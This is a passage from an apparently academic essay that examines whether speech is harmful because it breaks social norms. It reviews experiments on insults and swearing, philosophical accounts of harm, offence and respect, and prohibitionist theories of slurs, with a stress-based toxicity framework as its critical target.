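Berezin and colleagues cited one experiment on insults in both 2023 and 2026 to support the claim that people feel stress when they witness harm to others. Struiksma, De Mulder and Van Berkum (2022), in *Do People Get Used to Insulting Language?*, showed 79 female students at Utrecht University 540 short statements while recording their EEG and skin conductance. A third were insults, such as "Linda is horrible". The rest were compliments, such as "Linda is impressive", and neutral descriptions, such as "Linda is a student". Half of the statements used the participant's own name and half used another woman's. The researchers attributed the statements to three fictional men.

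Insults produced a larger P2 wave than compliments did. The wave shrank for every kind of statement during the session, but the gap between insults and compliments stayed the same. The gap also didn't depend reliably on whose name appeared. A later response, starting after about 350 milliseconds, was larger for insults at first, but the difference was gone by the last third of the session.

Skin conductance was no higher after insults than after compliments, and it was lower after both than after neutral statements. This counts against using the experiment as evidence that insults cause stress, even insults to the participant herself. The students' own names raised skin conductance across all three kinds of statement, so they did notice when a statement was about them.

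Struiksma and colleagues think that the P2 reflects attention to the strongly negative word as the reader retrieves its meaning from memory. This would explain why it didn't matter who "horrible" described, and why the effect appeared even though the students had agreed to read insults from men they didn't know, in a laboratory that permitted them. Insults break a norm in ordinary life, but probably no one broke one here. A few students still said afterwards that they had felt insulted, so the words kept some of their force in the laboratory.

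Some of the neutral statements described a woman as "a person", and the researchers wonder whether readers found this so odd that it aroused them. If so, a statement that defied expectations about normal conversation produced more arousal than an insult did. That would fit the early part of Berezin and colleagues' route, in which an utterance defies an expectation, but not the later part, since "Paula is a person" poses little threat. The researchers offered this explanation only after seeing the results, and they note that neutral statements were also less common than statements that judged someone.

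The P2 results suggest that a repeated insult can keep attracting attention after the more deliberate response to it has faded. Joyce, who has answered the complaints line for twenty years, might therefore still notice every insult even though she no longer dwells on any of them. However, the students' session contained about 70 minutes of statements from imaginary men, so it can't show what happens after years of abuse from real callers.

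### Swear words and euphemisms

Bowers and Pleydell-Pearce came closer to separating a forbidden word from its meaning in *Swearing, Euphemisms, and Linguistic Relativity* (2011). They measured the skin conductance of 24 volunteers who read words aloud. The list contained two very offensive English swear words and a euphemism for each, "F-word" and "C-word". It also contained "glue" and "drum", with the invented substitutes "G-word" and "D-word". The volunteers knew what each substitute stood for, and after each item said whether it referred to a swear word.

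The volunteers' skin conductance rose more when they read the swear words than the euphemisms. They didn't respond differently to "glue" and "G-word", so the use of a substitute doesn't explain the difference. If the euphemisms had the same meaning as the swear words, something other than meaning must have caused the extra response. People disapprove of the swear words much more than of the euphemisms, so the broken norm is an obvious candidate.

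The volunteers weren't breaking a norm, however. They had read a warning about the swearing before they signed up, and the researchers had told them to say the words. Bowers and Pleydell-Pearce attribute the response to conditioning. After years of hearing a word in angry or embarrassing situations, people come to react to its sound, much as an animal reacts to a bell that has often preceded a shock. On this view, a norm may help create the response, for example when parents scold a child for swearing, but the word can later trigger the response even where no norm forbids saying it.

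Research on bilingual people supports this explanation. In 2003, Harris and colleagues found that native Turkish speakers had stronger skin responses to taboo words in Turkish than in English, although they knew the words in both languages. If knowing that a word is taboo were enough to cause this reaction, the responses should have been about equal. People usually learn the taboo words of their first language as children, when they have more opportunity to form an emotional association with the sound.

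The swear words and their euphemisms may also have differed in meaning. "F-word" names a word and also signals that the speaker would rather not offend. Bowers and Pleydell-Pearce admit that such differences could be the whole explanation, but they point to cases in which people took offence when nobody had meant any. In December 2010 the BBC presenter James Naughtie mispronounced the surname of Jeremy Hunt, then the culture secretary, as the C-word. Andrew Marr made the same mistake later that day while discussing Naughtie's. Some listeners were amused and others were very offended, even though the word was plainly a slip.

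The broadcast is a better example of a norm violation without hostile meaning than any of the laboratory experiments, because the presenter broke a norm against saying that word on morning radio without meaning to insult Hunt. But listeners may have complained because they felt the presenter had broken a rule, because they had a learned reaction to the sound of the word, or both. The BBC also didn't measure listeners' heart rates, so their offence isn't evidence of stress.

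### Separating the breach from the meaning

To isolate the effect of breaking a norm, researchers would have to compare reactions to the same words in a setting that permits them and one that forbids them. A learned reaction to the sound of the words should be about the same in both settings, so any difference would have to come from the norm or from something that changes with it. Berezin and colleagues propose a similar comparison, "same act, different context", for testing toxicity-detection software. It could also test whether their account is right about people.

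In a hypothetical experiment, volunteers solve puzzles with a partner over headphones. First, half of them listen to a group of regular players who swear freely and tell one another who is playing badly. The other half listen to a group that rebukes anyone who does either. The researchers use Krupka and Weber's paid rating task to check that the volunteers have understood each group's norms. During the game, the partner, who is actually a recording of an actor, makes one of two remarks.

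| Partner's remark | In the group that permits it | In the group that forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| "This bloody puzzle!" | Neither breach nor threat | Breach only |
| "You're the weakest player here." | Threat only | Breach and threat |

Each volunteer hears only one remark, so that the researchers can connect a later rise in cortisol to it. They measure skin conductance over the next few seconds and take saliva samples over the next 40 minutes. The sessions are held in the afternoon, when cortisol is steadier. The researchers also ask how distressed the volunteer felt and whether the partner broke a rule. The deception is feasible, since 48 students in *Apology Isn't Good Enough* (2012), an experiment on anger, wrote essays to be evaluated by a partner who didn't exist.

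If breaking a norm is enough to cause stress, the remark about the puzzle should be more stressful in the group that forbids swearing. If only threats to standing matter, that remark should cause little stress in either group, and the remark about the player should cause the same amount in both. If breaking a norm matters only when it accompanies a threat, "You're the weakest player here" should be more stressful where such comments are forbidden.

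That last result would be hard to interpret, because a norm can change what words convey. Where players rank one another all the time, the remark is ordinary information, but in the polite group the partner has broken a rule to say it, which suggests real contempt. The extra stress could then come from the perceived contempt rather than from the breach itself. Asking volunteers what they thought the partner meant would help, but people often can't separate their reasons for being upset. The remark about the puzzle avoids most of this problem because it isn't about the listener.

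The experiment would also need far more people than took part in most of the studies above. Researchers would need about 130 people in each condition, or 520 for all four, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.35 standard deviations between two groups. A norm that volunteers learned ten minutes ago may also affect them less than one they have lived with for years. Researchers could recruit from real communities instead, such as a rugby club and a church choir, but the members would differ in many ways besides their norms.

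If the remark about the puzzle caused no stress in either group, Ana's "This damn projector" would probably break a norm without causing stress, so Berezin and colleagues' definition wouldn't count it as toxic. The definition could still apply to the manager's question about her figures, but breaking the rule might matter mainly because it showed Ana how little the manager respected her.

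## Can a breach of convention harm or wrong anyone?

If the manager's rude question upset Ana mainly by showing a lack of respect, the broken rule mattered because of what breaking it conveyed. Moral and legal philosophers have long argued about such cases, often while asking what a state may punish. They distinguish between upsetting people, making their lives go worse, and treating them in a way they have a right to object to. An act can do any one of these without the others, and measuring stress can't show which of them it did.

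Suppose an auditor called Victor visits Ana's department. He shakes hands with each of her colleagues, but he glances at Ana's outstretched hand and moves on. Shaking hands is a convention in the sense Bicchieri gives to rules of etiquette, and bowing would serve just as well if everyone did it. Victor has taken nothing from Ana and hasn't said a word to her. If he has harmed or wronged her, the explanation must lie in the convention or in something the convention makes possible.

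### Harm, offence and nuisance

Most later writers start from the distinction between harm and offense that Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, drew in *Harm to Others* (1984) and *Offense to Others* (1985). For Feinberg, to harm people is both to set back their interests and to wrong them. Their interests are the things they have a stake in, such as their health, income and reputation.

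An example in *Rethinking the Offense Principle* (Simester and von Hirsch, 2002) shows why both parts are necessary. A thief steals an old shirt that the owner had forgotten and would have thrown away. This wrongs the owner but makes his life no worse. The shirt ends up with a destitute man, but the owner finds out and selfishly takes it back. The destitute man is now worse off, but he had no right to the shirt, so the owner hasn't wronged him. On their view, neither man has suffered a harm.

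Feinberg sometimes blurred the distinction between harm and wrong. He thought that a trespasser who takes one unseen step on someone's land sets back the owner's interest in sole possession. Simester and von Hirsch object that everyone could be said to have an interest in not being wronged, so this reasoning would make every wrong a harm by definition. The same objection applies to conventions. Saying that Victor harmed Ana because she has an interest in people following the rules of greeting would only restate that he broke those rules.

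Feinberg treats offence as an unpleasant state of mind that falls short of harm. *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense* (Simpson, 2018) lists disgust, shock, embarrassment and affront to a person's values among the forms of offence. All of them seize a person's attention. In Feinberg's examples, you are riding a bus to an important appointment when other passengers begin to eat vomit or mutilate a corpse. You can't look over your notes, and you can't easily get off. When the ride ends, the feeling passes and leaves you undamaged. Offence also requires awareness, whereas people can be harmed without knowing it, for example when a colleague secretly ruins their reputation.

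Feinberg compared offence to a nuisance such as a neighbour's noise. A nuisance restricts people's freedom to get on with their own business, which gives the state a reason to regulate it, though other reasons may outweigh this one. In his view, lawmakers should weigh how intense and widespread the offence is, and how easily people could avoid it, against how much the conduct matters to the person who engages in it, whether it could be done at another time or place, and its value to society. Free expression always counts as valuable, and the case for a ban must be strong because Feinberg presumed in favour of liberty.

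Ana may feel Victor's snub sharply, but she is the only person who does, and the feeling will probably fade by the evening. She couldn't have avoided the snub, since she was at work. If Victor acted out of spite, his conduct had little value to weigh against her feelings. If his religion forbids him to touch women outside his family, the refusal matters a great deal to his way of life, although he could have greeted her with a nod. No sensible legislature would make either refusal a crime. An employer or a website's moderator has milder measures than prison, so they could reasonably act on slighter offence, but they would still be acting against something like a nuisance.

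Feinberg would need a further fact to call the snub harmful. Perhaps the director sees it, assumes the auditor has found something wrong with Ana's accounts, and gives her next project to somebody else. Or perhaps Victor treats her this way every week until she becomes ill. Berezin and colleagues' definition of toxicity mentions only stress, which may or may not be harmful in Feinberg's sense. Stress that ends with the meeting is much closer to a nuisance, while stress that damages someone's health is a setback to an interest. A high value of σ in their framework doesn't show which of these has happened, so another argument is needed to show that an offensive act is also harmful.

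### Harm to a society

One such argument is that a breach damages the group whose norm it is, even when no individual is worse off. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim supplied part of it in *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893). He held that an act is a crime because it shocks sentiments that members of a society share, and that people don't find it shocking merely because the law forbids it. When they punish the offender, they reaffirm those sentiments and strengthen their ties to one another.

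Durkheim later imagined a community of saints with no murders or thefts, where small faults that ordinary people overlook would cause the same scandal as crimes do elsewhere. Similarly, in an office with otherwise perfect manners, Victor's snub might cause a scandal. This explains how a group comes to regard an act as serious, but it doesn't show that the act does any damage. Durkheim also thought that some crimes were useful. Socrates was a criminal under Athenian law, but his independence of mind helped prepare the way for a new morality.

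Patrick Devlin, an English judge, used a similar picture of society to justify punishment. In 1957 a government committee under John Wolfenden had recommended decriminalizing private homosexual acts between consenting men, arguing that some private morality is not the law's business. Devlin replied in a 1959 lecture, *The Enforcement of Morals*, that shared ideas, including ideas about how people ought to live, hold a society together. If those bonds loosen too far, the members drift apart. He concluded that a society may use the law to protect its morality, just as it uses the law of treason to protect its government.

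Devlin thought the law should tolerate as much individual freedom as the society could survive, and intervene only when ordinary people, such as jurors, felt real indignation and disgust. Victor's snub would fall far below that level. But Devlin's argument is closer in structure than anything in Feinberg to the claim that speech is harmful because it breaks a norm. On Devlin's view, the act is dangerous because it departs from a morality people share, whatever that morality contains.

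The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered Devlin in *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963). He agreed that no society could exist without some shared morality, such as rules against violence and dishonesty. But he said Devlin had moved from this reasonable claim to the idea that a society is identical with the morality it has at a given moment. If that were true, any change in a society's morality would mean that one society had ended and another had taken its place. Hart also pointed out that Devlin had no evidence that people who depart from accepted sexual morality are hostile to society in other ways. Parliament followed the Wolfenden committee's advice for England and Wales in 1967, and the society Devlin worried about has survived.

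The handshake illustrates Hart's point that a society can change its conventions without ceasing to be the same society. Many firms gave up shaking hands in 2020 because of the coronavirus. Their employees nodded or touched elbows instead, and nobody thought they had become different firms.

Devlin later explained that he meant immoral acts can threaten society, as subversive acts can threaten the government, not that every such act does. He concluded that no kind of immorality is beyond the law's reach in principle. This is more plausible, but it gives up the general link between breach and harm. Whether a particular breach weakens a group becomes a question of fact, and the answer depends on what the norm does for the group.

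Simester and von Hirsch describe two ways in which this can happen. The theft of the worthless shirt does the owner no harm, but if people could take such things freely, nobody could rely on owning anything. Each theft weakens a system that benefits everyone. People can also lose something because they expect a wrong. A passenger who knows that a couple will probably be having sex on the bus may stop taking it and lose a useful way of getting around. Similarly, a woman who expects insults whenever she posts on a forum may stop posting, even on days when nobody would have insulted her.

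A better-known claim of this type is the 1982 "broken windows" theory of James Q. Wilson and George Kelling, two American writers on crime. They argued that if a neighbourhood tolerates graffiti and rowdy behaviour, respectable residents leave and serious crime follows. Twenty years later, Simester and von Hirsch found little empirical support for the theory. They also object to blaming the person who draws graffiti for a burglary that somebody else freely chooses to commit. A moderator who removes a rude joke because rudeness may one day encourage threats relies on the same kind of reasoning, and needs evidence that rudeness leads to threats.

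### Respect and arbitrary forms

Victor's snub is unlikely to threaten society, but Ana might understandably take it personally. A second argument is that conventions give people a way to show respect for one another, so breaking one can express contempt, even if a different convention would have worked equally well.

*Appearing Respectful* (Buss, 1999) develops this into a theory of manners. Respecting people means acknowledging their dignity, a value they have simply as persons. Philosophers usually describe doing this indirectly, by letting other people's goals limit how you pursue your own. Buss argues that this isn't enough. In a community where nobody ever cheats, coerces or obstructs anyone else, people might still examine their fingernails whenever you try to talk to them. They would leave you free to live as you choose, but they would treat you as if your feelings and opinions didn't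 matter.

Respect therefore also requires direct acknowledgement, which Buss thinks only politeness can provide. If people dropped "please" and said "Pass the salt, you are worthy of respect," the new phrase would be an odd way of being polite. The forms of politeness can be arbitrary. Buss takes an example from David Hume, who reported that a host in Spain left his house before his guest to show that the guest was now its master, while hosts in other countries left last as a mark of deference. Buss includes offering a hand to someone you are meeting for the first time among the things that politeness requires.

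Buss admits that she can't prove this conception of respect. A critic might say that the people with the fingernails are merely unpleasant. She replies that rudeness can make people doubt their own worth, and that this is hard to explain unless courtesy is part of acknowledging that worth. The pain of rudeness could also be a learned reaction, like the reaction to the sound of a taboo word. But Buss's argument applies even if Ana feels no pain, because it depends on whether Victor treated her as someone who deserved a greeting.

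Eidelson (2023), in *The Etiquette of Equality*, explains that once a convention gives people an easy way to show respect, deliberately leaving it out naturally suggests disrespect. In the segregated American South, white people routinely denied Black women the title "Mrs.", an insult that Martin Luther King Jr. described in his letter from Birmingham jail. The title has no value in itself, but withholding it was insulting because white women received it automatically. Victor's snub works in the same way. If he had shaken nobody's hand, he would have seemed cold or worried about germs, but he singled Ana out by shaking everyone's hand except hers.

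The theory does not treat every rule of etiquette as a moral requirement, or every breach as a wrong. For example, you may have to shove a stranger rudely out of the path of a car. Some codes are also bad by the standard of manners itself. Buss describes a code by which Brahmins in India ritually humiliated Untouchables and required them to call their own children by words for young animals. A Brahmin who broke this code by speaking courteously to an Untouchable would have acknowledged that person's dignity, which the code required him to deny.

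### Whose meaning counts?

Victor may not have meant anything by it. He might have a painful wrist or have been thinking about his train. The philosopher Cheshire Calhoun argued in *The Virtue of Civility* (2000) that such facts don't decide whether an act is uncivil. In her account, civility is the display of respect, tolerance or considerateness. A display works only if other people can understand it, so it needs a common language, which social norms provide. Love (2017), in *Civility*, discusses Calhoun's example of a man who carefully walks around his neighbour's lawn while saying sarcastically that he won't step on the precious grass. He respects the neighbour's wishes about the lawn but displays contempt. Victor may do the reverse, thinking well of Ana while displaying disrespect for her, because she and her colleagues have only social norms by which to interpret his act.

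Love thinks this gives society too much authority. In his example, Mina lives under a dictator who had her family killed. Visitors to a house in her country show respect for their hosts by blessing the dictator's portrait beside the door. Mina can't bring herself to do it, so she turns to her hosts instead, bows and thanks them. On Calhoun's account she has failed to display respect, although she feels it and is trying to show it. Love would let her explain herself and agree with her hosts on some other sign. He adds that people from different backgrounds will often misread one another, so they need the chance to say what they meant before anyone labels them uncivil.

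Calhoun allows that civility may conflict with genuine respect, and that people then have to weigh one against the other, so she can accept that Mina is right to refuse. The disagreement is partly about whether to use "civil" for the outward sign or for the attitude behind it. Moderators see the sign but have to guess at the attitude. They will punish Mina if they go only by the sign, but if they accept every explanation, anyone who insults people can escape punishment by claiming to have been misunderstood.

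Eidelson offers a position between the two. In his example, law students are discussing a Supreme Court ruling against sodomy laws, and one student objects that the court's principle would also protect bestiality. The objection doesn't logically imply that gay sex and bestiality are morally alike, but many gay listeners will predictably hear it as an insult. If the student could foresee this and had no good reason to put the point that way, the listeners may be right to take offence at the carelessness, even though they were wrong about the insult. By the same reasoning, if Victor knows that people take his refusal to shake hands as a snub, he owes Ana a brief explanation.

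Eidelson doesn't think this settles the matter. If the class treats the student's argument as an insult, it confirms the misunderstanding and makes people more alert to possible slights. Gay students might then hear more remarks that they have reason to find offensive. He accepts that norms of this kind have moral weight, but warns that attention to the signs of equality can distract people from treating one another as equals.

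### Offence that wrongs someone

Feinberg's theory does not depend on these arguments about meaning. He held that when nearly everyone takes intense offence at an act with little value, the state may ban it even if their reasons are bad. Simester and von Hirsch think this gives the audience too much power. If enough people found beggars irritating enough, Feinberg's test could support a ban on begging, although beggars may have no other way to live. A criminal conviction also condemns the offender, and it is unfair to condemn people for something others merely dislike.

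They therefore add the condition that offensive conduct must wrong someone. Suppose you can't stand a stranger's luminous orange tie. Such ties are indeed "not done", but this shows only that he is unconventional. To have a real complaint, you need a reason beyond your dislike and the broken rule of dress. You would have one if he wore the tie to annoy you at your birthday party, knowing that you hate the colour, or if he wore it to an Irish society's ball on St Patrick's Day, where orange is an insult.

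Insults supply such a reason, because people have a claim not to be deliberately demeaned. Convention determines which words and gestures are demeaning, but the wrong is the disrespect they express. Simester and von Hirsch therefore call the role of convention "intermediate". The same person may be equally upset by nakedness on a public bus and on a nudist beach, but only the nakedness on the bus disregards the terms on which the people there have agreed to meet. By this standard, Victor wrongs Ana if he meant his refusal as a snub and she could understand it as one. He doesn't wrong her if he didn't see her hand, even though he has broken the same convention in front of the same people.

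Wrongs of this kind don't depend on anyone's distress. Simester and von Hirsch's view therefore explains the abusive call to Joyce better than the Contextual Stress Framework, in which the call scored close to zero. They can say that the caller wronged Joyce as much as he would have wronged a trainee, even though the trainee would have suffered more.

Simester and von Hirsch's condition also deals with harmful norms. They imagine that people in Alabama still observe a convention against physical contact in public between people of different races. An interracial couple hold hands in a park, and the other visitors are appalled. The couple, like the woman who spoke up in the village council, would get a high toxicity score among those around them. Simester and von Hirsch conclude that holding hands isn't offensive at all, because the convention violates the couple's rights and leaves nobody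 with a good reason to object.

Wronging someone can lead to harming them, though the two are different. Racial insults may cause illness, or wear down people's confidence until they take less part in public life. Such insults may also lead bystanders to think less of the target, who then loses work or friends. Simester and von Hirsch suspect that offensive acts are worth criminalizing only if they do some harm of this sort. Even then they would hesitate, because offensive acts are often a form of expression, and people who live among others with different values need to tolerate a fair amount of offense.

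### Taking offence as a defence of standing

The philosopher Emily McTernan, in *On Taking Offence*, is more interested in what Ana does next than in how other people assess her feelings. The book's first example of an affront is someone not shaking your outstretched hand. McTernan defines taking offence in three parts, which Bennett (2024) quotes in *Should I get angry*. Ana perceives Victor's act as an affront to her social standing. As a result, she feels estranged from him, if only for a moment. She then tends to act in ways that show withdrawal, perhaps by answering his questions curtly and leaving him to find the coffee himself.

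Social standing here means how others regard and treat a person, including the things she values about herself, such as her competence or her religion. Following the sociologist Erving Goffman, McTernan thinks people constantly renegotiate their standing in small encounters. By snubbing Ana, Victor in effect proposes that she matters less than her colleagues. If she smiles and lowers her hand, the others may think she has accepted the proposal. By responding coolly, she rejects it and shows Victor and everyone watching that the norm of greeting still applies to her.

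Feinberg made unpleasantness part of what offence is, but McTernan's handout for a lecture at Harvard, *On Giving and Taking Offence* (2024), describes offence as "not always a hurt". Ana, for example, might enjoy freezing Victor out. If McTernan is right, an angry reply under a post may show that the person who wrote it is defending a position, but it does not reliably show how much stress that person feels. A researcher who infers stress from signs of offence could therefore overestimate it.

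McTernan's account also suggests how tiny affronts can add up to harm. One missed handshake won't change Ana's position at the firm. But if Victor passes over the women at every firm he visits, and other auditors do the same, people learn whose opinion counts and begin to act accordingly. The harm lies in the resulting hierarchy, to which each gesture contributes a little. This is a causal claim, though, and it will be true of only some conventions.

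People can take offence without good grounds. A baronet who expects clerks to stand when he enters may sincerely perceive an affront when Ana stays in her chair. He meets all three parts of the definition, but he claims more than he is entitled to. McTernan thinks offence can also restrain people who claim too much, and here the clerks may take offence at his demand. Power affects who succeeds in restraining others this way. The Harvard Gazette's *Why are you so offended?* reports her remark in the lecture that an eminent professor need only raise an eyebrow, while a student has to protest more loudly. So the strength of a reaction is a poor guide to whether anyone has suffered an affront that matters.

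Bennett's main objection is that McTernan doesn't explain why Ana should be offended rather than angry. McTernan's description of offence, as a way to resist an affront and defend one's standing, sounds just as plausible if you replace "offence" with "anger". McTernan replies that anger attacks while offence withdraws, and that offence suits small slights and demands less of the person who feels it. Bennett answers that mild irritation suits small slights too. Offence can also be confrontational, as when a man in a pub picks a fight with someone who has stared at him. Offence may be useful to Ana because it is less tiring than anger, but that doesn't show that Victor's behaviour deserves it.

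Bennett suggests that withdrawal is fitting because of what it symbolises. A worshipper kneels because being physically low corresponds to being humble before God. Members of a moral community owe one another certain signs of recognition, and they also owe it to one another to uphold the community's standards. When somebody violates those standards, it is fitting for the others to withhold a few of these signs for a while. If Ana keeps her hands in her pockets when Victor leaves, she answers his gesture in kind, but she also breaks the convention. If the breach alone were what mattered, the two refusals would be equally bad. On Bennett's account they are not, because hers responds to a wrong.

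### A handshake that breaks the rules

Shortly before he leaves, Victor goes down to the loading bay. By long custom, the firm's managers don't shake hands with drivers. Victor offers his hand to Marek, who is surprised and pleased, and two managers nearby are disgusted. This time Victor has broken a convention by shaking a hand, and the theories differ more clearly on this case than on the snub.

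Of these theories, only Devlin's could make the breach itself the source of harm, and only if the custom were part of the morality that holds the firm together. Hart would reply that the firm can survive a change in its manners. Durkheim can explain the managers' disgust without implying that Victor has damaged anything. Feinberg would count the disgust as offence, but it is slight, and the greeting has some value for Marek and Victor. In Feinberg's sense, Victor harms someone only if he both sets back that person's interests and wrongs them, and he has done neither.

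Calhoun might find that Victor showed respect to Marek and, by the firm's standards, a little disrespect to the managers. Buss would call the custom bad manners because it teaches managers to treat drivers as unworthy of a greeting. For Simester and von Hirsch, the managers are in the same position as the visitors in the Alabama park. McTernan can agree that the managers feel an affront to their standing, and add that they have claimed more standing than they should.

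If Victor had walked past Marek's outstretched hand, he would have been following the local custom. Marek might not even have minded, because he had worked there for years. On Buss's view, Victor would still have failed to acknowledge him. This kind of wrong therefore doesn't require a breach of convention, and the handshake with Marek shows that a breach isn't sufficient for it either.

Berezin and colleagues can still say that broken norms help explain why speech hurts people, because without shared conventions Ana couldn't have recognised the snub. But "harmful because it breaks a norm" doesn't distinguish Victor's snub from his handshake with Marek. The snub wrongs Ana if it withholds respect that he owes her, and it harms her if she then loses something that matters to her life. The accounts department might put ν, the perceived breach, at 0.8 for the snub, and the managers might give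 the handshake the same score. To tell the two acts apart, somebody has to judge whether each norm deserves to be kept, and nobody can settle that from the managers' reactions.

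## Slurs: is the word offensive because it is banned?

A slur is a word that disparages people for belonging to a group, such as a race, a religion or a nationality. Most slurs have a neutral counterpart that refers to the same people. Nearly everyone thinks the rule against slurs is worth keeping, but philosophers disagree about what makes a slur so much worse than its counterpart. Some say the offence comes from breaking the rule, which is the answer that failed for Victor's handshakes.

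Several discussions of slurs avoid printing real ones by using "mudblood", an abusive word in the Harry Potter novels for a witch or wizard whose parents have no magic. The neutral word is "muggle-born". When Draco, a bigoted schoolboy, calls his classmate Hermione a mudblood, the natural explanation of the offence is that the word means something nasty, perhaps "muggle-born and therefore inferior".

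In two 2013 papers, Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore argued that slurs offend because they are taboo, a view philosophers call prohibitionism. According to Popa-Wyatt's summary in *Slurs, Pejoratives, and Hate Speech* (2020), the targeted group or its representatives forbid the word, and anyone who then uses it offends by violating the ban. The ban is a moral judgement rather than a law. Lepore and Stone add in *Pejorative Tone* (2018) that it takes hold only if enough people agree. Jesse Jackson once treated "black" as a slur, for example, but the idea didn't catch on. Such a ban is close to a social norm in Bicchieri's sense.

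### The argument from quotation

The main argument for prohibitionism is that a slur still offends in sentences that don't assert its supposed meaning, such as "Hermione is not a mudblood." If the word only attributed inferiority to Hermione, this sentence would deny that she is inferior, just as "Mary is not Italian" denies that Mary is Italian, and nobody should mind it.

Perhaps the insult is something the speaker takes for granted. Someone who says "John has not stopped smoking" takes for granted that John used to smoke, despite the "not". But a speaker can avoid such an assumption by attributing it to somebody else, as in "Mary said that John stopped smoking, but he never smoked." Una Stojnić and Lepore, summarising their book *Inflammatory Language* in the Croatian Journal of Philosophy (2025), point out that this doesn't work with slurs. Someone who says "Draco said that Hermione is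 a mudblood, but I don't think muggle-borns are despicable" has disowned the contempt but may still give offence.

Quotation is a stronger case because it makes a word's meaning irrelevant. You can check that "cromulent" has nine letters without knowing whether it means anything. If "mudblood" were a real slur, the sentence "'Mudblood' has eight letters" would still be offensive. A ban easily explains this, since it can cover every utterance of a word, whatever the speaker is doing with it. In an example from Lepore and Stone, a child reports that Aunt Mary said "shit", and the parent replies that the child shouldn't say it either.

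How much quoted slurs offend is debatable. Lepore and Stone observed that the New York Times and every major American broadcaster banned slurs even in quotation. But Lepore reports in *Inflammatory Language* (2024) that the Times published an essay by John McWhorter in 2021 that spelled out the n-word, with a note explaining the decision. Its editors evidently thought that quoting the word needed a justification and that they had a good enough one.

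Antony (2025), in *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, imagines a prosecutor who apologises to the court and then repeats exactly what Draco said before he attacked Hermione. Muggle-borns in the room might find this painful, but Antony thinks it would be a different kind of pain from the kind a hateful use would cause. If so, the two uses may offend for different reasons. Jeshion (2025), in *Slurs, Inflammatory Language, and the Specificity Problem*, objects more generally that the argument from quotation proves that meaning can't explain all the offence slurs give, but not that it explains none of it. In Jeshion's own theory, a slur expresses contempt as part of its meaning, and it can also offend by calling up stereotypes, recalling past oppression and breaking a taboo.

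### Stricter bans and exempt speakers

Some slurs are much more offensive than others, even when they target the same group. This is hard to explain with many theories of meaning, which give every slur for a group roughly the same content, such as "bad because they belong to it". A prohibitionist can say that some bans are stricter than others, as with other rules. Ana's firm might reprimand an employee for using one word and fire an employee for using another.

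A ban can also have exemptions. Suppose Marek and two other drivers come from the same country and greet one another with the local slur for people from there. None of them minds, but they would be furious if Tom, the director, used it. If the insult were part of the word's meaning, the meaning would have to change with the speaker. It is simpler to suppose that the drivers have excused one another from a rule that still applies to Tom, however friendly he is.

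Neither explanation goes very deep. A stricter ban may well produce stronger offence, but people presumably had some reason for making it stricter.

### What the ban leaves unexplained

The most common objection to prohibitionism is that we seem to ban a word because something is wrong with it. Lepore now accepts this objection. In 2024 he wrote that prohibitionism appears to get the order backwards, since a slur is taboo because it is offensive.

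Elisabeth Camp objected in 2013 that a ban by itself doesn't separate slurs from profanity or explain how slurs affect their victims and witnesses. Ana's firm forbids both the slur for Marek's countrymen and "damn" (as in "this damn projector") in meetings, but only the slur demeans anyone. Lepore and Stone also note that adults who know one another well can agree to ignore the rule against swearing, and that a comedian can mock it as prudish. A comedian who uses a slur is playing with the audience's belief in fairness as well as with a rule about words.

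Other taboos produce no slurs. Some religious people won't say God's name because they hold it sacred, and people once avoided naming the devil for fear of summoning him. Lepore also mentions the nineteenth-century bans on Ukrainian, Polish, Lithuanian and Belarusian in the Russian Empire, which didn't turn the words of those languages into slurs. This example is weaker because a government imposed the bans, and a prohibitionist can say that a word becomes a slur only if the people it names support the ban on moral grounds. The taboo on God's name is a better counterexample because it has moral support, although that support comes from believers, who aren't the ones the word names.

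### A group's say over its name

To explain why people ban a word, Anderson and Lepore argued that names are often an important part of a group's culture, so a group's right to run its own affairs plausibly includes a say over what others call it. If the group may permit a name, it may also forbid one, even when nothing else is wrong with the word.

Stone was inclined to doubt that this could explain how much slurs hurt. Then he remembered that nothing used to infuriate him more than being called "Matt" instead of "Matthew". "Matt" is not a bad name, and millions of people use such short forms affectionately. But somebody who knew his preference and ignored it would have shown how little it mattered to them, much as people can show or withhold respect through arbitrary forms of politeness. For some names, then, the prohibitionist is right that the offense comes entirely from breaking the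 rule.

A ban on the word explains too little about slurs. A stranger who calls someone "Matt" without knowing that he prefers another name has made an innocent mistake. But if a stranger shouts a slur at Marek in the street, it may frighten him, even if he has never told anyone what he prefers to be called.

Members of a group may also disagree about its name. Antony recounts how "black" replaced "Negro" as the usual word in the United States. Stokely Carmichael, who popularised the phrase "black power" in a 1966 speech, argued that "Negro" implied inferiority. In a 1968 poll more than two thirds of black Americans still preferred "Negro", but by 1974 most preferred "black", and major news organisations dropped the older word during the 1970s. There was no ban on "Negro" yet in 1966, so Carmichael had to give people a reason to object to the word.

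### Associations, sounds and histories

Lepore and Stone tried to supply the missing reason without giving slurs a special meaning. They start from the logician Gottlob Frege's observation that "dog" and "cur" apply to the same animals but bring different things to mind. Frege called this difference colouring or shading, and Lepore and Stone call it tone. Words acquire tone from many sources, such as a buried metaphor or the people who used them most memorably. The most threatening slurs remind listeners of people who tried to destroy the targeted group, and a speaker who repeats the word seems to take those people as a model.

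Lepore and Stone compare such slurs to burning crosses, a symbol of the Ku Klux Klan. Virginia has a law against burning a cross to intimidate people, although threats are already illegal. A special law makes sense if the symbol has a power that an ordinary threat lacks. They suggest that a community may likewise ban a slur to protect listeners from associations they can't help having. They still call themselves prohibitionists, and they think listeners also react to the deliberate violation. But on their version of prohibitionism, many bans exist because the words were already harmful.

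Stojnić and Lepore moved further from taboo as an explanation because words that only sound like slurs can offend even when no ban covers them. In 1999 a white aide to the mayor of Washington described a budget with an old word for "stingy" that sounds like the n-word but has a different origin, and a black colleague complained. In 2020 a professor at the University of Southern California was explaining how speakers of different languages fill pauses when he said a common Mandarin filler that also sounds like the slur. Some students said it had caused them pain.

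Stojnić and Lepore conclude that the associations belong to a sound or a written shape, which they call an articulation, regardless of which word it expresses. They also give examples where changing the written shape reduces or removes the offence, even though the word stays the same. "Mudbl\*\*d" is still the word "mudblood", but the asterisks make it much less offensive. Writers can use either of two characters in a Mandarin name for the Yao people, one containing the sign for "person" and the other the sign for "beast". Both are pronounced the same, but only the second is offensive.

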